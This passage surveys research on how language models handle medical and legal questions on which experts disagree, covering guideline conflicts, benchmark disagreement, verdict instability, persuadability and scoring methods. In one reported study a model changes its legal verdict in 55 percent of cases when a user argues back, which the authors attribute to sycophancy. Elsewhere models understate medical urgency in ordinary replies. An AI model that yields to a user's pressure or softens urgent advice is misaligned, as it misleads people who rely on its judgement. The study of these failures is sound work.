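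Following a guideline can also lead an assistant to miss the cause of a patient's symptoms. In another of their examples, an 87-year-old woman with heart failure had swollen feet, a side effect of the blood pressure drug diltiazem. She was also taking furosemide, which treats swelling but worsened her potassium deficiency. Her doctor stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide. OpenEvidence recommended more furosemide and described its advice as "guideline-directed".

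Kaul and Khurshid chose these examples to illustrate a problem, so the examples do not show how often it occurs. They criticise the use of evidence in the Mayo case but do not claim that the final treatment plan was wrong. They recommend training and testing medical AI on the outcomes of real treatments. That could expose mistakes in guidelines, but it would not settle the ME/CFS dispute until researchers properly recorded the harms of graded exercise.

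### A register of known conflicts

Another approach is to list the known conflicts in advance. *ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that does this for ME/CFS using Grok-4.20, a general-purpose language model. The system searches 1,706 passages from ten sources, including NICE and IQWiG. Its register lists four conflicts, over graded exercise, CBT, the diagnostic criteria and the name of the illness.

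The program compares each question with a list of trigger phrases. If one matches, it checks whether the retrieved passages take different positions. If they do, it ranks the conflicting passages higher and instructs the model to report both positions with their sources. If they agree, it tells the model there is a consensus. When no phrase matches, the program ranks passages about known conflicts lower to keep them out of unrelated answers. A patient who asks about exercise in words that aren't on the list may therefore be less likely to be told about the conflicting advice.

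Chen tested ARCagent on 1,200 questions. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, checked each answer for a list of required points. ARCagent scored 95.3 percent overall, compared with 91.1 percent for Grok-4.20 alone. On questions about conflicting guidelines, it scored 92.5 percent, compared with 87.6 percent for Grok-4.20 and 90.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the other models.

The improvement is less convincing than these scores suggest. Chen wrote both the system and the benchmark. Three medical graduate students who rated a sample of 50 question-answer pairs scored plain Grok-4.20 slightly higher than the system, 94.1 against 93.6. The system still scored 91.9 percent without any of its guideline passages, so most of its performance came from the underlying model.

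One of Chen's sample answers also shows that a system can find a conflict and still describe one side of it misleadingly. When asked whether doctors still recommend graded exercise, ARCagent answered that IQWiG reports a low-certainty, short-term benefit from structured activity in some subgroups. The trials did suggest some benefits, but the answer omits IQWiG's conclusion that it could not weigh them against the harms. Chen also says that plain Grok-4.20 didn't mention NICE's advice against the therapy, but the printed answer does.

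A more accurate reply could be just as short:

> NICE advises against graded exercise with fixed increases but allows flexible activity plans that stay within your energy limits. Germany's IQWiG found small average benefits in two trials but could not rule out serious harm, so it reached no overall conclusion. If a clinic offers you "graded exercise", you could ask whether the increases are fixed and what happens if you get worse.

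### Patients with several diseases

Guidelines can give conflicting advice even when their authors do not disagree. A panel on kidney disease may recommend a drug that a panel on low blood pressure warns against. Each panel may be right about its own patients, but someone with both conditions gets opposite instructions.

Xie and Du looked for such conflicts in 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs that also protect the heart and kidneys. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, first translated each recommendation into a rule of the form C ⇒ A, where C describes the patients and A the action. Their program then used a logic solver to check whether a patient could meet the conditions of two rules that required incompatible actions.

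| Type of conflict | How the two groups of patients relate | Pairs of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | They are the same | 37 |
| Implication | One group is part of the other | 115 |
| Local | They overlap, but neither contains the other | 2,442 |

Local conflicts make up 94 percent of these pairs, although the paper's abstract gives 90.6 percent. In one example, one rule recommends the drugs for diabetic patients with reduced kidney function, while another forbids them for patients whose low blood pressure causes symptoms. Most doctors would treat the second rule as an exception to the first. A single warning like this can also produce many pairs by conflicting with many recommendations. The count therefore does not show that experts disagreed 2,442 times. The 37 intrinsic conflicts are better evidence of disagreement because they give opposite advice for the same patients, such as whether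 to stop the drugs when the kidneys have almost failed.

On a test of 226 pairs of rules, the program achieved an F1 score of 0.861 for detecting conflicts. F1 combines precision, the share of reported conflicts that are real, with recall, the share of real conflicts that the system finds. GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored 0.298. Its precision was 0.75, but it found only 19 percent of the real conflicts, while the program found 90 percent.

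The comparison probably favours the program. Xie and Du drew the test pairs from the program's own output. Experts corrected the pairs, but the test may still omit conflicts that the program missed completely. Only 20 of the 97 conflicts in the test were local, although local conflicts were by far the most common type in the guidelines.

The translation into rules was also unreliable. An expert who checked 565 rules found that 80.1 percent were exactly right. Most errors left out context, such as a section heading that limited the advice to people with diabetes. A few changed the strength of a recommendation, for example by turning "should be considered" into "recommend". As with coded tax rules, the solver cannot detect these mistakes. Xie and Du had to correct the rules by hand before they counted the conflicts in the table.

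### When doctors grade an assistant's answers

Doctors can also disagree about whether an AI system has given a good answer. HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, includes 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. For each judgement, a physician read a health conversation and a model's reply, then decided whether the reply met a specific criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, looked for the causes of disagreement by first breaking down the variation in physicians' judgements. The identity of the physician accounted for 2.4 percent and the criterion for 15.8 percent, leaving 81.8 percent unexplained. The unexplained variation includes differences in quality between replies, which every physician might judge the same way, so it is not all disagreement.

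They then compared cases using labels that physicians had agreed on separately. Uncertainty was "reducible" if the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, and "irreducible" if the medical question itself was uncertain.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

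The odds of disagreement were 0.39 (0.28/0.72) with reducible uncertainty and 0.15 (0.132/0.868) with none, a ratio of about 2.55. Genuine medical uncertainty made almost no difference to these odds.

The physicians in HealthBench judged whether a reply met a criterion and did not give their own views on treatment, so the results do not show that medical controversy is rare. Suppose a model tells an ME/CFS patient that experts dispute the value of CBT, and the criterion is that the reply acknowledges uncertainty. A doctor who supports NICE and a doctor who trusts PACE could both mark it as met, and HealthBench would record agreement even though they disagree about the treatment. The "irreducible" label also covers questions on which every expert agrees that nobody knows the answer.

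Some disagreement also goes undetected because only two physicians judged the reply in 94 percent of cases. If one doctor in five would reject a particular reply, two doctors chosen at random would disagree about it only 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). Kaul and Khurshid show that clinicians disagree on factual questions too. The two clinicians disagreed on 25 percent of 5,105 judgements about whether a reply was free of factual errors.

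The result for reducible uncertainty is more useful because it suggests that doctors find replies harder to judge when facts are missing. An assistant that asks for those facts might avoid some of the disagreement. But the effect may be modest, because the type of uncertainty explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. The ratio of 2.55 is also not adjusted for differences between the criteria, so some of the gap may exist because certain criteria are harder to apply.

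### Agreeing about the uncertainty but not the answer

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 914 cases in which the task is to decide how urgently a person needs care. There are four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Five emergency physicians rated each case that did not already have a suitable label, and they disagreed substantially about 217 cases.

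When twelve models had to choose an urgency level for the 527 cases with one clear answer, their accuracy ranged from 53.3 to 85.3 percent. They tended to convey less urgency in ordinary replies. Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate at choosing a level, understated the urgency in 7.1 percent of cases when choosing a level and in 25.6 percent when writing an ordinary reply. In emergencies, models often suggested calling the doctor first and mentioned the emergency department only later. Cautious wording can therefore hide an answer that the model can give correctly.

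The models were also too uniform on the disputed cases. The pooled answers of three leading models gave one level a majority in 91.2 percent of them, while the physicians' ratings were comparably concentrated in only 8.3 percent. (How to score a model against a panel of experts is a separate problem.)

Linzmayer and colleagues then examined 20 cases in which the physicians' ratings ranged from staying at home to going to the emergency department. They showed GPT-5.4 the ratings and asked it to explain the uncertainty and choose a level. Another emergency physician saw the ratings and chose a level, then rated the model's explanation from 1 to 5 without knowing that a model had written it.

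The physician agreed with the model's choice in only 10 of the 20 cases, and with the panel's middle rating in only six. Yet the physician rated the model's explanations 4.75 on average and never below 4, even when rejecting its choice.

One case involved a person with pupils of different sizes after a head injury. The physician and the model agreed that the key question was whether the difference was new, but the physician recommended the emergency department and the model recommended staying home. An old photograph might have answered the question, so an assistant should ask for one before it describes the case as a dispute among experts. If nobody can find out whether the difference is new, doctors may reasonably disagree about how much risk to accept.

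The finding is encouraging, but it comes from one physician and 20 cases, all chosen because the model had changed its own answer after it saw the ratings. The model could also see from the ratings that doctors disagreed, so the test does not show that it would have recognised the uncertainty without them.

A further experiment suggests that telling a model that experts disagree can lead it to misjudge urgency. Linzmayer and colleagues took 40 cases on which every physician had agreed and showed GPT-5.4 invented ratings that made the physicians seem divided. The model understated the urgency of six of the 20 emergencies, assigning one to home care, and overstated the urgency of two of the 20 cases that needed only home care. The researchers concluded that it still relied mainly on the medical details, but they found signs that the false ratings had influenced some of the errors. They did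 not report its answers to the same cases without the ratings, so it is unclear how many errors the ratings caused.

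## What models do with legal questions that divide judges

A judge's dissent is written proof that competent experts gave different answers on the same record. Several groups have therefore used split decisions, those with at least one dissent, to test language models on contested questions. A dissent is an imperfect sign of a hard question, as the police-chase case *Scott v. Harris* showed, but it lets researchers collect such questions by the hundred.

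### The same question asked twenty times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) uses 500 federal appeals decisions in which one judge dissented. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, without hinting at who had won. The summaries changed the parties' names because models have almost certainly seen the original opinions in training.

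Each question ended by asking which party should prevail. The researchers gave three models from late 2024 each question 20 times in identical words. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to zero. They called a model unstable on a question if it did not name the same winner every time.

| Model | Questions with unstable verdicts | Verdicts that agreed with the court |
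|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 of 500 (10.6%) | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 (43.0%) | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 of 500 (50.4%) | 46.4% |

One of the questions came from a dispute over a Colorado law. The state refused to release certain records of criminal charges to anyone who planned to use them to solicit business, and two lawyers and the director of a treatment programme argued that this violated their right to free speech. Over 20 calls each, GPT-4o split 12 to 8 between the two verdicts, Claude 11 to 9 and Gemini 10 to 10. The verdict depended largely on whether the restriction went further than necessary, and each model answered yes in some calls and no in others.

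A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The answers gave different weight to the same arguments. A person who receives one of these answers therefore can't tell from its quality that another call to the model would have produced the opposite result.

The percentages in the table don't distinguish mild from severe instability. A model counts as unstable whether it names one party 19 times out of 20 or splits ten to ten. If a model splits 14 to 6, two people who ask it the same question will get opposite verdicts 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

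These models did not repeat themselves even at temperature zero, and the companies do not publish enough about their systems to explain why. One possible cause is that computers round numbers slightly differently when they add them in a different order, and the order can change when a company spreads the work over many machines. A tiny difference can change one word early in the analysis, and the model then builds the rest of its answer on that word.

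Blair-Stanek and Van Durme expected a good model to agree with the courts slightly more than half the time, since the winning side probably had somewhat better arguments. They report a margin of error of about one percentage point, which would make the small departures from 50 percent meaningful. But they calculated it as if all 10,000 calls to each model were independent, although repeated calls on one question usually give the same verdict. Allowing for this would widen the margin to about four points, and all three models would then be barely distinguishable from chance, if at all.

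The courts' rulings also settled these questions. The Tenth Circuit upheld the Colorado law in 1994, and a Denver lawyer advising a client in 1995 would have looked up the ruling and told the client about it. The models had no search tool and no real names to search for, so the experiment does not measure how well a legal research product would do, but it suggests that weighing a summary of the arguments is a poor substitute for finding the decision.

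### Results for newer models

The paper appeared in a conference volume in 2026, after the companies had replaced all three models. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also ran a smaller test on o1, which works through a problem at length before answering. Its answers were unstable on 14 of 50 questions (28 percent), although its temperature was fixed at 1.

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested models released in 2025 and early 2026 on 15 split decisions. In one test, which gave the models only the facts and the legal question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most common verdict 97 percent of the time, GPT-5.1 93 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 92 percent.

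These figures count verdicts, while the earlier ones count questions, so they are not directly comparable. If a model is unstable on 20 percent of the questions, splitting 14 to 6 on each, and always gives the same verdict on the rest, it will still give its usual verdict 94 percent of the time. The newer models are probably steadier than GPT-4o was, but they still change their verdicts on some hard cases. These results may not hold for the stronger models released since.

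### Why stability is a poor test for a dispute

An assistant could not reliably detect a dispute by running the fund manager's question 20 times and checking whether the verdict changed. All 500 questions in the split-decision results had divided a panel of judges, but Claude 3.5 gave the same verdict all 20 times on 447 of them. This method would therefore have missed 89 percent of the disputes.

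*Silicon Formalism* (2026) gives another example of a model answering uniformly where judges disagreed. In an earlier experiment, American judges had decided whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a car accident. Under one version of the rules, changing where the accident happened reversed all of GPT's verdicts. The same change shifted the judges' verdicts by only 48 percentage points, so some judges must have disagreed on identical facts, though GPT's answers alone would have made the question look easy.

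An unstable verdict is also hard to interpret, because the 500 questions include no settled ones for comparison. If a model is unstable on half of all contested questions, a change of verdict is strong evidence that experts disagree when the model is unstable on only 5 percent of settled questions, but no evidence when it is unstable on half of those too. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme did not set out to measure the rate for settled questions, and without it nobody can tell how strongly a changed verdict indicates disagreement among experts.

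The comparison of the three models gives some reason for pessimism, because most of the instability is peculiar to each model. If features of the questions had caused most of it, the models should have been unstable on the same ones. But the correlations between their stability scores were only 0.12 to 0.18, so one model's score explains at most about 3 percent of the variation in another's. The questions do matter a little, since all three models were unstable on the same 24 questions, compared with the 11 or 12 expected by chance.

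Asking several models does not remove the difficulty. The three agreed with one another in 70 to 79 percent of comparisons, far more often than they agreed with the courts. The summaries may have favoured one side on some questions, or similar training may have given the models similar leanings. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) also found that models' answers to 25 questions about what is reasonable tended to resemble people's but varied less. A client in Boston who gets the same answer from three chatbots should still ask what the First Circuit has decided.

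### Verdicts that depend on the advocate

People who consult a chatbot about a dispute often supply their own arguments, which can change its verdict. Suttle and Lillis studied how large this effect is. They start from the premise that a judge has to be open to persuasion but should not decide for whichever party has the more skilful lawyer.

One study used five recent split decisions each from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales and the Irish Supreme Court, plus five American split decisions from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's collection. Four models acted as advocates, writing arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. A judge model then received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each party, each written by a different advocate, and had to name a winner. The study ran about 24,000 trials with 20 judge set-ups, some of which used the same model with more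 or less time to reason.

The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random. A judge model that ignored the quality of the advocacy would therefore let each advocate win about half the time. For a pair of advocates who meet in n trials and win m₁ and m₂ of them, the persuadability of the judge model is

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n.

The score is the more successful advocate's win rate minus 0.5, so it is 0 if the advocates win equally often and 0.5 if one of them always wins.

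Every judge model favoured some advocates over others. Averaged over all pairs, the more successful advocate won between 58 and 70 percent of the time. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, the figure ranged from 63 to just over 90 percent. The table shows five of the set-ups.

| Judge model | Better advocate's win rate in the most lopsided pairing | Verdicts that changed when the order of the parties was reversed | Usual verdict when given no arguments |
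|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 73% | 18% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1, more reasoning | 72% | 17% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 92% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 90% | 16% | 92% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 72% |

GPT-5-nano changed its verdict in more than half of the trials when the other party's argument came first. It looks the most resistant to good advocacy in the first column of figures, apparently because it could not distinguish good arguments from bad ones. The larger models more consistently favored the same party in a given case, so their resistance more plausibly reflects an assessment of the merits.

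Reversing the order of the parties has no legal significance, but Suttle and Lillis conclude that it had a substantial effect beyond ordinary instability. This is convincing for some models but not for all. A model that gives its usual verdict 92 percent of the time will contradict itself in about 8 to 15 percent of pairs of identical calls, depending on whether its unusual verdicts cluster in a few cases. Gemini contradicted itself in 11 percent of pairs when the order was reversed, which is within that range, so the order may have made no difference to it. Claude, by the same calculation, would contradict itself in only 3 to 6 percent of identical pairs, but it did so in 18 percent when the order was reversed.

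In a further experiment, each model first decided a case without arguments, then read an argument for the opposite result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict 11 percent of the time when the argument came in a fresh prompt and 55 percent when it came as a user's reply to Claude's earlier answer. GPT-5.1 changed its verdict less often after a user's reply (11 percent) than in a fresh prompt (17 percent). Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's result to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which training for helpfulness can produce. A fund manager who dislikes the first answer and argues back might therefore get a different one, with no new facts or law to justify it.

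The results would be less worrying if the winning advocates had simply raised better legal points. To test this, the researchers gave some advocates a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case. If only legal content mattered, the summary should have closed much of the gap between strong and weak advocates, but it narrowed the gap only slightly. Content did have some effect, because when a model argued against itself, the version with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51 to 68 percent. The experiment can't measure how much of the remaining gap comes from rhetorical form, such as fluency and structure.

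Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments and chose the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge. Both ranked GPT-5.1 as the best advocate, as the judge models did. The judge models also consistently ranked GPT-4o as the least persuasive, but neither graduate did, so the models may respond to features that trained readers do not value. However, the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, barely more than chance, which makes them an unreliable standard. The study also did not test human judges, who may be just as susceptible to a good advocate.

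### Judge Newsom and the trampoline

Despite such results, at least one American judge has consulted chatbots about a disputed word. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a landscaper installed an in-ground trampoline in a family's garden in Alabama, and a child was later hurt on it. The landscaper's insurance covered claims that arose from "landscaping", but the insurer refused to defend the resulting lawsuit. Coverage seemed to depend on whether installing a trampoline is landscaping.

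The Eleventh Circuit ruled for the insurer in May 2024 without having to decide what "landscaping" meant. The landscaper had stated in the insurance application that the business did not install playground equipment, and under Alabama law the application was part of the policy. Judge Kevin Newsom agreed with the result but wrote separately to describe how he had asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" after finding the dictionaries unsatisfying. ChatGPT's definition included changes to a yard for practical purposes as well as for appearance. When Newsom asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted, both ChatGPT and Google's Bard answered that it could.

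Newsom argued that models learn from an enormous range of writing, from novels to online comments, so they can make "useful statistical predictions" about how ordinary people use words. Judges looking for a text's ordinary meaning usually rely on dictionaries and their own sense of the language, and a model might draw on much more evidence than either.

Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, Newsom considered whether the phrase "physically restrained" describes someone whom a robber threatens with a gun but never touches. He repeatedly asked several chatbots about the phrase and noticed that the wording of their answers varied but the substance stayed much the same. He suggested that the similarities might reveal a "common core" of meaning. *Extraordinary Meaning* (Miller, 2025) develops this idea into a method in which an interpreter generates many definitions and sorts them into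 categories to find patterns.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can show what it usually answers, and the patterns may point to an aspect of a word that the judge had overlooked. The answers are weaker evidence about a disputed case. Twenty definitions of "landscaping" could all mention lawns, shrubs and paths, which nobody disputes, and still leave the trampoline in Hart's penumbra. Claude 3.5 was unanimous on 447 split decisions, so a model can give the same answer every time to a question that divided the judges.

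### The case for models as interpreters

Law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman argued in a 2024 article that language models could help courts interpret contracts. Critics replied that nobody could check the results. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, published in the Harvard Journal on Legislation in 2026, James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein wrote that "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning", so no experiment could show that a model's reading was correct.

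Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, created a ground truth for one kind of question by hiding a negotiated term in real contracts. The term typically specified what would happen if a particular event occurred. People and language models saw the rest of the contract and a situation in which the missing term would matter, then predicted the term. Members of the public were right about half the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. Practising lawyers recovered 59 percent of the terms, and language models recovered 88 percent.

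Two further tests examined whether the models were only repeating standard contract terms. When the researchers rewrote other parts of a contract to favour the opposite party, the models' predictions moved in the direction the changes implied. When the parties had chosen an unusual term, the models still predicted it about 60 percent of the time, more often than any of the human groups. Even so, Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work and one-third from the particular contract's language.

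This is good evidence that a model can predict what two parties agreed. It answers Grimmelmann and colleagues only where a hidden answer exists, because the method depends on covering up a term that somebody wrote. Congress never wrote a definition for the limited-partner exception, so there is none to uncover. Arbel and Hoffman hope that the method might extend to wills, treaties and perhaps statutes, but they exclude contracts whose parties deliberately left a point unresolved. They also advise caution when the parties use words differently from the wider public, as members of a small trade or religious community might. They would treat a model's prediction as evidence that the other side can challenge, and they do not recommend that judges use models to draft decisions.

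### The case against

Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) tests whether a model interprets a contract the same way when the question is reworded. Choi took five contract disputes from Arbel and Hoffman's 2024 article, had a model write 2,000 paraphrases of each, and measured how the probabilities of the two possible answers changed. The probabilities were highly sensitive to the phrasing, the choice of model and the method of extracting an answer.

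Arbel and Hoffman reply that a shift in probability matters to the parties only if it changes who wins. They recalculated Choi's results for GPT-4.1 and found that the verdict changed in no more than 3 percent of paraphrases for two of the disputes, 2 to 9 percent for a third, and roughly 30 to 50 percent for the other two. They add that people are inconsistent too. On everyday questions of meaning, such as whether a taco is a sandwich, a typical person's answer was 21 to 23 points from the average human answer. GPT-4.1's answers were slightly closer to that average, Claude Opus 4.1's were about as far away, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were slightly further.

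The reply is fair as a comparison between one model and one person, but courts would not use models that way. Other judges are unlikely to share one judge's odd sense of a word, but if hundreds of judges consult the same model, they may all adopt its odd sense. A party that knows the model is sensitive to wording can also try many versions of a question and show the court only the one that produced the answer the party wanted.

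Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest test of question format in *Prompting from the bench*. They put 138 short insurance disputes, including one about whether a satellite navigation device is a car "accessory", to 15 models in nine formats. In some formats, they asked whether the policy covered the loss, "yes or no" or "no or yes". In others, they asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement, or to choose between two lettered options.

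Models gave the same verdict in all nine formats for only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute. Three models, which the researchers compare to a stopped clock, gave the same verdict on every dispute when asked the plain yes-or-no question.

The near-total lack of unanimity makes better models look less consistent than they are. One format asks whether the model disagrees with the statement that the person is *not* covered, which would confuse many people too. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, gave the same verdict in at least seven of the nine formats for 125 of the 138 disputes. But difficult wording explains only part of the inconsistency, because models were unanimous in only a third of cases even when the researchers set aside the four most troublesome formats.

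The study also compared the models with about 1,300 English speakers who had judged the same disputes in earlier research. GPT-4's answers were closest to theirs. On the plain yes-or-no question, its probabilities explained 60 percent of the variation in how many people thought the loss was covered. With the cut-off that best fit the human answers, those probabilities predicted the majority's view 83 percent of the time. Always answering "covered" would have been right 61 percent of the time.

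One of GPT-4's worst misses involved a sculptor who filled a bathtub with paint. The tub cracked and the paint damaged the house. The insurance policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4's answer strongly favoured coverage, but only 17 percent of people favoured it. The question focused on the words "internal source", and GPT-4's answer may not have accounted for the fact that paint is not water.

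Eric Martínez's *Traditional and Computational Canons* (2025) tested GPT-4 on past court cases. When lay people had a clear majority view, the model agreed with it 83 percent of the time, and Martínez concluded that models can track that view at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues, however, think that an error in every sixth case disqualifies a tool for judges. Martínez's comparison with courts is more useful, because a judge who rejects the model must rely on something else that also makes mistakes. But the comparison doesn't justify relying on a chatbot's answer in a particular case, since the judge can't tell whether that answer is one of the errors.

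Most of the models in the insurance study were small or had little training beyond predicting text. The researchers chose them to test the claim that reading a vast amount of text is enough. A follow-up by Dawson Petersen and two members of the same team, *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), tested GPT-5. With its reasoning mode on, GPT-5 was fairly robust to changes in format, but its answers still did not match people's well. This suggests that better models may stop being sensitive to format before they stop making mistakes about meaning, which would make those mistakes more consistent and harder to notice.

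Wording can matter for other legal tasks too, and someone who has just received a tax demand is unlikely to phrase a question as a law professor would. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* rewrote expert legal questions as a calm or a distressed member of the public might put them. One of three leading models was almost unaffected, while the effects on the other two were larger.

Neither camp's experiments address the historical meaning of technical terms such as "limited partner." In *K Alain*, the Fifth Circuit looked for what an informed reader would have understood the term to mean in 1977, not what ordinary people mean by it today. A model could match a modern survey perfectly and still get the 1977 meaning wrong.

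### Studies that force a verdict

None of these experiments shows whether a model would tell a user that a question is disputed. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked which party should win, then always sent a second request to get a single clear answer. Suttle and Lillis required a final line naming only the winner. In the insurance study, people could answer "can't decide", but the models had to choose between two answers.

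Forced choices make verdicts easy to count, but they can misrepresent what a user would see. In AcuityBench, the medical benchmark, models conveyed less urgency in ordinary replies than when they had to pick an urgency level. Legal answers could also change with the format. In an ordinary reply, a model that picks the State of Colorado when forced to name a winner might explain that judges have disagreed and describe both positions, or it might answer confidently without mentioning the dispute.

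*Judge AI* (2026), by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, comes closer to asking about disagreement. They first asked GPT to decide an appeal that real judges had decided in an experiment, then asked it to predict how many of 25 American judges would vote each way. The gap between GPT and the judges in how often they upheld the lower court's decision grew slightly, from 0.21 to 0.23, and Posner and Saran write that the new results "seem meaningless". This result doesn't show whether a model would warn a user that judges would disagree, because it might correctly predict disagreement even if it couldn't estimate how the votes would split.

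Much of the material for a direct test already exists. Researchers could take the facts of a split decision, phrase the question as a client would, and let the model answer freely. They would have to remove the paragraphs of argument from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's summaries, because two opposing arguments would reveal the dispute. They would also need settled questions of similar length and difficulty, to detect a model that calls everything disputed. Lawyers could then record whether each reply reported a dispute, described both sides accurately and identified which court's ruling now applies.

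The long analyses that the models wrote before naming a winner could give a first indication of whether models say when a case is close or courts disagree. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's expert checked pairs of these analyses for unsound reasoning, but the published results count only which side the models picked.

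## Scoring answers when experts disagree

Most benchmarks compare a model's answer with a single correct one. Suppose a benchmark includes the Boston analyst's question, and the answer key is "exempt". A model that answers "exempt" gets full marks. Another model's answer describes the management and passive-investor readings and notes that the First Circuit has yet to choose between them. A strict grader marks this answer wrong because it doesn't match the key, and a lenient one looks only for the side it seems to favour. If the First Circuit later adopts the passive-investor reading, the first answer will turn out to be wrong, while the second was accurate at the time.

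Such a key also rewards guessing. If a model gives exemption a 55 percent chance, its expected score is 0.55 points for answering "exempt" outright and zero for answering that the point is disputed. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that models keep stating falsehoods partly because training and testing reward guesses in this way.

### Keys based on a majority

On questions of judgement, the answer key is often the majority view of a panel. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, show how disagreement among experts limits the score an expert can expect. If each expert has a 60 percent chance of giving the majority answer, another equally good expert should expect to score only 60 percent. On 100 such questions, that expert has about one chance in 60,000 of scoring 80 or more.

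The same effect can hide a weak model. Elangovan and colleagues compared Gemini 3 with three radiologists on 500 chest X-rays that five other radiologists had labelled. One task was to spot medical devices. Where all five labellers agreed, the three radiologists were right 98 percent of the time and the model 72 percent. Where the five had split three to two, the figures were 67 and 62 percent. A test using only disputed X-rays would have made the model look almost as good as a radiologist, so the researchers recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement.

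An answer key based on the majority view can also make a model look better than any expert. If a panel of ten experts splits six to four on every question, a model that always picks the more popular answer scores 100 percent, while the experts average 60. The model's users would never learn that four of the experts disagreed with each answer.

### Label indeterminacy

Court decisions are an incomplete answer key because many disputes never reach the court whose ruling matters. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) examines this problem. A label is the outcome a dataset records for a case. It is indeterminate if an intervention, such as a settlement or a decision not to appeal, makes it impossible to know how the case would otherwise have ended. When a judge refuses bail, for example, nobody learns whether the defendant would have come back for trial. Likewise, Treasury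 Secretary Bessent's reported settlement does not reveal how a court would have ruled on the tax.

Legal indeterminacy, the claim that legal reasoning often fails to produce a single answer, is different from having an indeterminate label. Dworkin resisted that claim. A label can be indeterminate even when the law is fairly clear, as when a partner who plainly runs a Manhattan firm settles with the IRS without a court ruling. If the First Circuit rules on an analyst's case, the label is certain, but Hart could still say that the law had no answer until the judges chose one.

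Steging and Zbiegień tested how much the treatment of such labels matters. At the European Court of Human Rights, a Chamber of seven judges decides most cases, and a few go on to a Grand Chamber of 17, whose decisions are final. Their dataset had 5,902 Chamber cases and 191 Grand Chamber cases on the right to a fair trial. They treated only the Grand Chamber's decisions as true answers and compared nine ways of handling the rest. Five of the nine would treat a five-to-two Chamber vote for a violation as follows.

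| Method | Label for the case |
|---|---|
| Accept the Chamber's decision | Violation |
| Average the votes | 0.71 |
| Count any vote for a violation | Violation |
| Count any vote against a violation | No violation |
| Keep only unanimous cases | Left out |

They then trained the same language model on each set of labels and scored its predictions on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The model trained on the Chamber's decisions scored 14 on new Chamber cases and −5 on Grand Chamber cases. The model trained only on the Grand Chamber's decisions scored 0 on Chamber cases and 19 on Grand Chamber cases. The test included just 34 Grand Chamber cases and scores varied widely between training runs, so the experiment cannot show which method is best. It suggests that a model learns to predict whichever decision-maker supplied its labels. A benchmark that uses the Tax Court's decisions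 as its answer key would similarly favour models that answer as the Tax Court would.

### Scoring against the spread of opinion

Averaging the experts' votes preserves how divided they were, which a majority label discards. A benchmark can use this information by having a model predict what share of experts would choose each answer, then scoring the prediction with the Brier score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

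Suppose six of ten experts choose answer A, and a model assigns a 95 percent probability to an expert choosing it. The model's squared error is (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 for each expert who chooses A and 0.95² = 0.9025 for each who does not, so its average error is 0.6 × 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.9025 = 0.3625. A model that assigns 60 percent has an average error of 0.24.

| Model's probability for A | Result under a majority key | Expected Brier score |
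|---|---|---|
| 95% | Right | 0.3625 |
| 60% | Right | 0.24 |
| 40% | Wrong | 0.28 |

The first two models score the same on plain accuracy, and the third fails. The third ranks above the first on the Brier score, because its 40 percent is closer to the real split among experts than the first model's 95 percent.

If q is the share of experts who choose A and p is the model's figure, the expected score is

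(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second part depends only on how the experts split. It is 0.24 for a six-to-four split and zero for a unanimous panel, so even a perfect model will score worse on a benchmark with more disputes. Graders can subtract this part, or compare models only on questions with similar splits.

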